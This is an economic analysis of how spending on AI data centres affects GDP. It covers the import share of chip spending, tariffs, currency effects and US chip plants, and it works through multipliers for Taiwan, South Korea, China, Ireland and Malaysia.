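The standard ways for a government to keep more of the spending at home are to tax imports or let its currency fall. Both make foreign goods more expensive relative to domestic ones so that buyers will switch, but AI companies have almost no domestic chips to switch to.

A 25 percent tariff on the hardware raises the cost of a $100 unit to $118.75, so a company with the same $100 billion budget buys 16 percent fewer units. Payments to foreign suppliers fall by $11.8 billion, which a textbook calculation would count as a GDP gain of $21.5 billion. But domestic work also falls, by $3.9 billion, which lowers GDP by $7.2 billion. The remaining $15.8 billion of the budget goes to the US Treasury. GDP rises by the textbook amount only if the government spends all of that revenue on American goods, and the gain then comes from a tax on data centres that finances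 public spending.

The case for tariffs is stronger than usual in this market. A supplier that keeps 75 cents of each dollar as profit could absorb a 25 percent tariff and still earn a large margin. If output is fixed and the buyer has no other supplier, economic theory predicts that the seller will pay most of the tax. American buyers also make up so much of the market that Korean firms could not easily replace them. But as long as other buyers are also waiting for memory, Samsung can sell to whoever pays the full price.

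The United States has not tested the effect of tariffs on AI hardware because, as the Cato Institute points out, President Trump exempted such hardware from his global tariffs in mid-2025. The administration evidently judged that a tariff would slow data centre construction more than it would speed up the building of American chip plants.

A weaker dollar would do even less to redirect the purchases. Econbrowser cites an estimate, for 1990–2011, that only about 35 percent of a change in the dollar's value eventually reaches American import prices, so a 10 percent fall in the dollar would raise them by about 3.5 percent. At that rate, the dollar would have to lose roughly 60 percent of its value to raise chip prices as much as the shortage did between January and October, and the shortage brought no visible return of production. A weaker dollar would not change where the memory comes from,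 but it could still raise GDP by helping American exporters of other things.

### American chip plants

Building factories in the United States would eventually reduce the reliance on imported chips. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. In March 2025 it raised its planned investment in the state to $165 billion, and that October it and Nvidia presented the first Arizona-made wafer, or disc of silicon, for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors. TSMC had planned to make more than 600,000 wafers a year at its first two Arizona plants. That is around 3.5 percent of its worldwide capacity of about 17 million wafers in 2024, although the worldwide figure includes many older and simpler chips.

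Cost is a fairly small obstacle to making the chips in the United States. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from the Arizona plant would cost between 5 and 20 percent more than those from Taiwan. In Epoch AI's example, manufacture and packaging account for $10,000 of a $50,000 server, so raising that cost by 5 to 20 percent would make the server 1 to 4 percent more expensive. Buyers have already accepted much larger price increases for memory.

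The same arithmetic limits the gain to American output. If all of that $10,000 of work moved to the United States, domestic production would rise by 20 cents for each dollar spent on servers, and GDP by about 36 cents at k = 1.82. That is about double the 18 cents that a dollar of hardware now adds at customs values. But most of the packaging still happened in Taiwan when Arizona produced its first Blackwell wafers, so the chips had to cross the Pacific twice. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on a plant near TSMC's in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. The memory would still come mostly from Korea. The new plants also need lithography machines from the Netherlands, so much of the spending to build them goes to imports too.

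TSMC took four and a half years to go from announcing its Arizona plant to starting volume production there, so estimates of how this year's AI spending affects this year's GDP can safely treat the location of chipmaking as fixed. Estimates for the early 2030s should allow for a lower μ.

### Where the simple arithmetic still works

For 2024 and most of 2025, the simple model approximated the construction-phase effect well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics index for Asian chips rose only 8 percent between January 2024 and December 2025, and hardware arrived in growing quantities. Even in the first quarter of 2026, about 14 points of the 18 percent rise in companies' spending on computers, or roughly four-fifths, came from buying more equipment rather than from higher prices.

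When prices move more than that, one extra term repairs much of the formula. Let v be the share of additional spending that buys more volume, with the rest going to higher prices abroad:

Effect per dollar = v(1 − μ)k

| Share of extra spending that buys volume (v) | Similar to | Effect per dollar, μ = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 and most of 2025 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | Computers, first quarter of 2026 | 0.45 |
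| 0.33 | Korean memory, October 2026 | 0.19 |
| 0 | Fixed supply | 0 |

For whole campuses, v in late 2026 is probably between the values in the two middle rows, since memory is only part of a server and construction crews were still adding buildings. Nobody publishes this figure, but an analyst can approximate the effect on domestic output by multiplying inflation-adjusted construction and installation spending by k and leaving out the hardware, which avoids guessing v for each component.

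The simple model also works for a single company deciding whether to build, because one extra order barely moves the price of memory. The model's estimate for the local economy can be right even when supply is fixed. But if the racks for a new campus in Virginia would otherwise have gone to one in Texas, the country gains nothing.

Fixed supply would also soften a moderate downturn. If the hyperscalers cut their hardware budgets by a tenth, memory makers with margins above 70 percent could lower prices sharply and still find it worthwhile to keep producing. Much of the cut would then fall on Korean profits, and American crews would keep installing nearly as many racks as before. Cheaper memory would not offset a collapse in demand for data centres, because developers would have no reason to finish buildings that nobody wanted to rent.

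## Chip-exporting countries and countries that host foreign-owned data centres

American companies' spending on imported hardware becomes income abroad, mostly in East Asia. In the two-country model, a dollar of AI capital spending raised foreign output by $1.53, more than twice the gain in the United States. The model assumed that foreigners save or pay in tax half of any extra income and spend 5 percent of it on American goods. Taiwan and South Korea publish enough data to check both guesses.

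### Taiwan sells more and South Korea charges more

Taiwan depends on American AI spending more than any other supplier does. De Soyres and colleagues estimate that its AI-related exports to the United States reached about 14 percent of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025. When Taiwan reported 8.21 percent growth for the following quarter, its statistics minister, Chen Shu-tzu, told the Taipei Times (2025) that growth had beaten expectations mainly because of American cloud companies' spending on AI hardware.

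Taiwan's real GDP grew 8.68 percent in 2025, according to the annual report of its central bank, the CBC. Exports added 20.02 percentage points to growth and imports subtracted 13.36, leaving 6.66 points from trade. Household consumption added only 0.68 points.

Growth then sped up. Taiwan's statistics office expects 13.28 percent for 2026, the most in nearly 48 years (黃, *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元*, 2026). The central bank forecast 3.67 percent in December 2025. It doubled that forecast in March, mainly because American cloud companies were spending more than it had expected and Taiwanese suppliers were expanding to keep up (CBC, *Domestic Economic and Inflation Outlook (2026 Q1)*, 2026).

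South Korea's real growth looks ordinary by comparison. KDI puts it at 1.1 percent for 2025 and 3.7 percent for the year to the second quarter of 2026.

| Growth over a year earlier, percent | Real GDP | Real household consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2025 | 8.7 | 1.5 |
| Taiwan, third quarter of 2026 | 14.4 | 5.5 |
| South Korea, 2025 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| South Korea, second quarter of 2026 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

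Korea has gained mainly from higher prices. Its GDP in current won was 29.7 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the fastest growth since 1979 (Im 2026, *Korea's Q3 growth revised up to 1.1% on chip exports*). Real GDP rose by about 3.4 percent over the same period, so the average price of what Korea produces rose by roughly 25 percent. Memory chips must account for most of that increase. Chip volumes rose too, since computers, electronics and optical equipment contributed 0.6 percentage points of the third quarter's 1.1 percent real growth.

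When American buyers pay higher prices for Korean chips, all the extra spending leaks out of the US economy. It raises real income in Korea, because a tonne of exported memory now buys far more oil and machinery. Korea's real gross national income, which includes this gain, was 18.7 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier (문, 2026, *한은 "1인당 국민소득 4.5만달러 넘을 듯"···가계 구매력은 1.9%↑*).

### Why the exporters' own multipliers look small

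Exporting countries also have import leakage. Taiwan's goods exports grew by $166 billion in 2025 and its goods imports by $89 billion, or 54 cents for each extra dollar of exports. In volume terms the ratio was two-thirds. Some of those imports were cars and food, but the central bank attributes the rise to inputs for exports and equipment for new factories. Taiwan buys memory from Korea, which in turn imports chipmaking machines, so the money spent on a Taiwanese server becomes income in several countries.

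The multiplier also depends on households spending what they earn, and in Taiwan earnings grew much more slowly than output. CBC reports that average real earnings rose 2.21 percent in 2025, the most since 2019 but a quarter of the rate of GDP growth. Industrial output per hour rose 16.68 percent, and industry employed 4,000 fewer people than the year before. The extra output needed almost no extra workers, so few additional people had wages to spend.

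The export industries also employ a small share of workers. Wu Dach-rahn, an economist at National Central University, told Focus Taiwan that electronics employs only about 1 million of Taiwan's roughly 11 million workers, and that many of the others noticed little benefit from the growth. The median household's disposable income rose 3.4 percent in 2025, before adjusting for inflation of 1.66 percent, according to 蕃新聞's *全年經濟成長衝11.05％ 上揚力道創39年來最強* (2026). The same figures show the gap between rich and poor households narrowing slightly, but disposable income leaves out the profits that companies keep and the rise in the value of people's shares, which accounted for much of the boom.

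Taiwan's saving rate rose from 41.14 percent of national income to 43.65 percent. Based on the central bank's figures, national income rose by about $116 billion in 2025 and saving by about $71 billion, so companies, households and the government together saved a little over 60 cents of each extra dollar. The two-country model assumed 50 cents for saving and tax combined.

Taiwanese households were spending more by 2026, with consumption up 5.5 percent in the third quarter. 黃 attributes the growth to profits, jobs and a busy stock market. Securities firms' revenue rose 77 percent on the year while that of hotels and restaurants rose 1.5 percent, so the gains were still uneven across industries. Spending by Taiwanese people abroad rose 15.5 percent, but the CBC points out that extra foreign travel raises consumption and service imports equally and so leaves GDP unchanged.

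If trade and investment are the first round, and all growth in household and government consumption is a response to it, Taiwan's multiplier was roughly 8.68/7.84, or about 1.1, in 2025. For the third quarter of 2026, when trade added 4.84 points and investment 6.41, it is 14.39/11.25, or about 1.3. These figures are too high because some consumption growth would have happened without the boom, although worries about tariffs held spending down in 2025. Even 1.3 is well below the electrician's 1.82.

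Dividing GDP growth by the contribution of net exports alone would give a misleading multiplier. The ratio rose from 1.3 in 2025 to 3.0 in the third quarter of 2026 because Taiwanese chipmakers imported far more machinery. An imported lithography machine adds to investment and subtracts from net exports, just as an imported server does in Virginia, so the split between the two categories is a poor guide to where the demand came from.

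Investment is the one channel through which the boom clearly leads to further spending in Taiwan. Many buyers of AI hardware have reserved capacity with advance payments or long contracts, 蕃新聞 reports, and suppliers have responded by building plants. Private investment was 24 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. The textbook multiplier leaves this effect out because it assumes that investment doesn't depend on how busy factories are. The new plants also make a reversal of the boom more dangerous for Taiwan, because exports and construction would fall together.

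Households responded even less in Korea. Real domestic income rose 15.6 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while household consumption rose 2.5 percent. Consumption is a little under half of Korean GDP, so households spent about 8 won more for every 100 won of extra real income, and they would have spent part of that anyway. In the third quarter, consumption fell 0.2 percent from the previous quarter, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3* (2026), and services output rose only 0.2 percent.

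There are two plausible reasons. The first is that the money initially went to Samsung and SK Hynix, and 문 estimates that households' purchasing power rose by just 1.9 percent. The second is that the Bank of Korea raised interest rates in July and again in August, to 3.00 percent, because inflation was high. In Lian and colleagues' model, such tightening roughly halves the share of a foreign boom that reaches the domestic economy. Saving a windfall also strengthens the currency in their model, and Im reports in another article that the won's gains have led to expectations of 1,200 to the dollar in 2027.

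Companies that save a windfall this year can still spend it later on dividends, bonuses or factories, and a one-year comparison will miss that spending. But the Taiwanese and Korean figures do rule out a large multiplier in the first year or so.

### What comes back to the United States

Taiwan's exports to the United States grew by $87 billion (78 percent) in 2025, while its imports of American goods grew by $1.5 billion (3.2 percent). Taiwan's national income rose by $116 billion, so its imports of American goods grew by a little over 1 cent for each extra dollar of income, compared with the 5 cents assumed in the two-country model.

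The American share may be somewhat higher than 1 cent. The customs figures exclude services such as software and cloud computing, and some American chipmaking equipment reaches Taiwan from factories in Singapore or Malaysia. More than half of the growth in Taiwan's imports came from South Korea and other countries outside its five largest partners, and a Korean firm that sells more memory to Taiwan may spend some of the proceeds on American products.

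Suppose foreigners spend 2 cents of each extra dollar of income on American goods and put 65 cents into saving and tax. With an import content of 0.75, a dollar of AI capital spending then raises American GDP by 50 cents in the two-country model, down from 59 cents, and foreign output by $1.23, down from $1.53. Without the foreign repercussion, the American figure is 45 cents. The repercussion adds perhaps 5 cents on the dollar, so ignoring it changes the American estimate little.

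Most of the money returns in another form. A country that sells more abroad than it buys has to acquire foreign assets of the same value, since the foreigners who owe it the difference must pay with something. Taiwan's surplus in 2025 was $181 billion, nearly a fifth of its GDP. Here is where the CBC found some of the money:

| Use of funds by Taiwanese residents, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Factories and companies abroad | 45 |
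| Foreign shares and bonds | 36 |
| Foreign bank deposits | 35 |
| Credit to foreign customers | 20 |
| Official reserves | 20 |

The central bank doesn't break these assets down by country. Much of the total is surely in dollars, but the effect on American output depends on which assets people bought. When a Taiwanese bank buys a US Treasury bond, it pays the bond's previous owner, and the purchase itself adds nothing to American output. Many such purchases together may lower American interest rates a little, which helps housebuilders. The $20 billion of trade credit is for goods that exporters had shipped but customers had not yet paid for. Where those customers were American, the money counted as leaking abroad had not yet left the United States.

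Foreign investment in factories differs from bond purchases because a plant in Arizona employs American builders. Some government money is also going into construction. South Korea agreed in late 2025 to invest $350 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal, and Im has reported that the US government wants another $7.6 billion of Korean money for a power project in Texas by the end of 2026. Power plants have high domestic content, so this spending adds to demand for American output more directly than a bond purchase does. It counts as an effect of AI spending only if Korea would not have made the investment without the chip boom, and the tariff threat that produced the deal had other causes.

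Americans also receive some of the profit as shareholders. Foreign investors own more than two-thirds of TSMC, and the dividends it pays to American pension funds count as American income. But the profits TSMC keeps count as Taiwanese, because national accounts assign a company's retained earnings to a foreign owner only when that owner's stake is large enough to influence the company. This rule also raises Taiwan's measured saving rate.

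### China builds with more of its own equipment

In *AI如何拉动中国经济* (第一财经, 2026), Lu Zhe, chief economist at the broker Soochow Securities, estimates that AI adds about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year to Chinese growth in 2025 and 2026. That is less than a tenth of China's growth. Lu puts AI's share of American growth at 15 to 20 percent.

The range comes from two methods. Lu first follows the American approach of adding the contribution of AI investment and subtracting that of AI imports, which gives 0.3 points for 2025 and about the same for 2026. The second method uses China's 2023 input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. Lu calculates that each yuan of AI industry output generates 2.07 yuan in the economy. This gives 0.4 points for 2025 and 0.4 to 0.5 for 2026, assuming that the core AI industry grows 20 to 30 percent.

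The second estimate is probably too high. A yuan of final sales cannot contain more than a yuan of value added, so a coefficient of 2.07 must either include later rounds of household spending or add up sales between firms, which counts the same components several times. If it does the latter, it measures turnover and isn't comparable with GDP growth.

The first estimate has the opposite problem. It subtracts imports from investment, which is sensible for the United States because it buys AI hardware, but this leaves out China's exports. In the first four months of 2026, China exported 1.53 trillion yuan of products closely related to AI, up 36.9 percent on a year earlier. The increase was worth about 0.9 percent of Chinese GDP over those months. Higher prices and imported chips account for some of that, but if even a third was Chinese value added in real terms, including exports would have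 doubled the estimate.

China's import content is lower than America's because its factories make most of what surrounds the processor, including circuit boards, power equipment, cooling systems and complete servers. American export controls lower it further by stopping Chinese companies from buying the best foreign processors. The same amount of data-centre spending therefore raises GDP more in China than in the United States. China still runs a trade deficit in AI-related products, but Lu expects it to narrow as Chinese firms replace foreign suppliers of memory, older types of chip and advanced packaging. Chinese companies also spend less than American ones, which Lu attributes to a strategy of getting more out of each unit of computing.

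### Hosting a data centre that somebody else owns

A country can also host data centres without making the equipment in them or being home to the companies that own them. Ireland has hosted American data centres for well over a decade, and Malaysia has become one of the main locations in Asia, with most of its new campuses in Johor, next to Singapore.

During construction, the spending affects the host country as it does the United States, but more of it leaks abroad. Suppose 75 percent of the cost goes abroad, and households in a small trading country spend half of the 60 cents they spend from each extra dollar of income on imports, instead of a quarter. The multiplier k is then 1/(0.4 + 0.3), or 1.43, and each dollar spent on the data centre raises GDP by 36 cents. When construction ends, the crews leave, and a large data centre needs perhaps one or two hundred permanent staff.

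Once it opens, the centre adds to GDP every year, but its measured contribution to the economy depends heavily on which statistic is used. In a hypothetical example, a foreign company spends $1 billion on a data centre, with $700 million going to equipment that lasts five years and $300 million to a building that lasts twenty.

| One year of operation | $ million |
|---|---|
| Sales of computing | 300 |
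| Electricity and other purchases from local firms | −60 |
| **Contribution to GDP** | **240** |
| of which wear and ageing of equipment and building | 155 |
| of which wages | 10 |
| of which corporate tax, at 15 percent of profit | 11 |
| of which profit belonging to the foreign owner | 64 |

GDP counts production inside the country whoever owns it, so it rises by $240 million. Gross national income (GNI) excludes the foreign owner's profit, so it rises by $176 million. Residents receive far less than that, because $155 million of it pays for replacing the owner's equipment, nearly all of which is imported. The other $21 million is wages and tax. Residents also earn something from selling electricity to the centre, less the cost of imported gas.

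Ireland is the best-known case of this problem. In 2015 its GDP jumped by about a quarter, mostly because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets into Irish subsidiaries. The Central Statistics Office responded with modified GNI (GNI*), which subtracts two items from GNI that effectively belong to foreigners: depreciation on imported patents and on aircraft owned by leasing companies, and the retained profits of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland while their shareholders stayed elsewhere. GNI* has recently been a little under three-fifths of Irish GDP.

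The adjustment was designed for patents and aircraft and doesn't cover servers, so in the example above GNI* would also rise by $176 million. Net national income, which subtracts all depreciation, would rise by $21 million. GNI* therefore still overstates how much Ireland gains from data centres, though by less than GDP does.

Irish GDP is a poor guide to Irish spending, as the quarterly figures show. In CSO's *Quarterly National Accounts Q3 2025*, investment rose 12.5 percent in three months and imports 10.4 percent, yet GDP fell 0.3 percent. Household consumption rose only 0.1 percent, and construction output fell. Modified domestic demand, a measure of spending that leaves out the imported patents and leased aircraft, rose 2.3 percent. In the second quarter of 2026 GDP rose 10.2 percent, according to the CSO, but it is implausible that Irish people became a tenth richer in three months.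 These totals cover all industries, and data centres are only one of the things foreign companies bring into the country.

Ireland's gains come largely through tax. It collected about €28 billion in corporation tax in 2024, excluding back taxes from Apple, and ten companies paid more than half. Most of that revenue depends on where American firms book their profits, which they could do in Ireland without having data centres there. The drawbacks are more closely tied to the data centres themselves, which use over a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity. Around 2022 the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new ones near Dublin. If a data centre takes a grid connection that a factory or housing estate would have used, the host country loses domestic production, and the statistics don't record that loss.

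Malaysia's national totals are less distorted so far, since its GNI has usually been only 2 to 4 percent below its GDP. Malaysia also packages and tests chips for foreign firms, so a small part of the imported equipment may contain Malaysian work. But the government has offered data-centre investors tax allowances on their capital spending. If an allowance eliminated the $11 million of tax in the example, residents would be left with $10 million a year in wages from the $1 billion building.

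### Renting computing from abroad

Most countries build few AI data centres and rent computing from American companies instead. Renting avoids a large bill for imported hardware, but they have to pay every year. Even at half the lowest rent that Carpinelli and colleagues found advertised for a rack of Nvidia chips, a country's firms would send more money abroad in the first year than if they had bought the rack. Renting would, however, spare them the cost of the building and electricity and the risk of owning outdated chips, and rents are falling.

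The effect on GDP depends on what the rented computing replaces. When a household in Chile pays for an American chatbot, consumption and imports rise equally and GDP doesn't change. When a Chilean insurer pays an American cloud company $100 and drops a local software contractor who charged the same, Chilean GDP falls by $100, because the contractor's value added is gone and the insurer's costs are unchanged. With the electrician's propensities, the total loss is $182 unless the contractor finds other work. If the insurer uses the computing to sell $150 of extra policies, GDP rises by $50 before any multiplier.

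As people spend more of their income on foreign AI services, the marginal propensity to import (m) rises and the multiplier (k) falls, but the effect is small. If households spent one more cent of each extra dollar on foreign AI subscriptions instead of domestic goods, m would rise from 0.15 to 0.16 and k would fall from 1.82 to 1.79. For now, countries that rent AI services from abroad lose less output from the smaller multiplier than from no longer buying from the local suppliers they used before.

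Trade statistics make it hard to see who receives the money. European customers of American cloud companies often sign contracts with a subsidiary in Ireland or Luxembourg. A German firm's payment to an Irish subsidiary is a German import from Ireland and adds to Irish GDP. The money reaches the United States later, either as a royalty or as the foreign subsidiary's profit, which is also how some chip designers' margins arrive. Such profit counts towards American GNI but not GDP.
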